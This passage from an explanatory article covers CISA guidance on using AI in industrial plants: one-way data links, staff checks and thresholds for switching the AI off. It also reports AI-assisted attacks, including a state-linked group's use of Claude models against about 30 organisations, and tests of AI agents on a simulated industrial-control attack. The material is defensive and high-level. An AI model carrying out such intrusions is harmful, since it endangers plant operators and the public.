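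Its most useful technical advice is to send data from the plant out to the AI and give the AI no permanent connection back into the control network. An intruder who takes over a maintenance model that can only receive data can't open a valve through it. The model's advice can still mislead staff, so CISA also recommends training them to check its output against other sensors.

The guidance is voluntary, and it tells operators to set thresholds for switching the AI off without saying how to choose them. It also acknowledges that current AI standards mostly suit office systems and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. An assessor can still check whether a plant follows much of the advice by asking for a diagram of every connection to the AI and watching staff run the plant with the AI switched off.

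### Attacks that use AI

For years, people have attacked energy systems without using AI. In 2015, intruders took over operators' computers in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. CISA expects AI-enabled attacks to increase as more companies install AI.

So far there is more evidence of AI helping people break into computer networks than of AI helping them damage equipment. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers. It said that AI did most of the work but that only a few break-ins succeeded. The group was seeking information, and the report described no interference with a plant. In December 2025, attackers disrupted communications with more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites, which continued to generate electricity. In the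 same campaign, the attackers used one of their destructive programs against a manufacturing company, and investigators suspected that a language model had helped write it.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested AI agents on a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models available by February 2026 completed fewer than two steps on average. Models have improved quickly since then, so plant operators shouldn't rely on that result.

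Most of the defences are the same whether or not an attacker uses AI. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install their own code. They made a mistake, and the plant shut down. The controllers had a physical key that could have blocked the change, but staff had left it in the position that allowed new programs.
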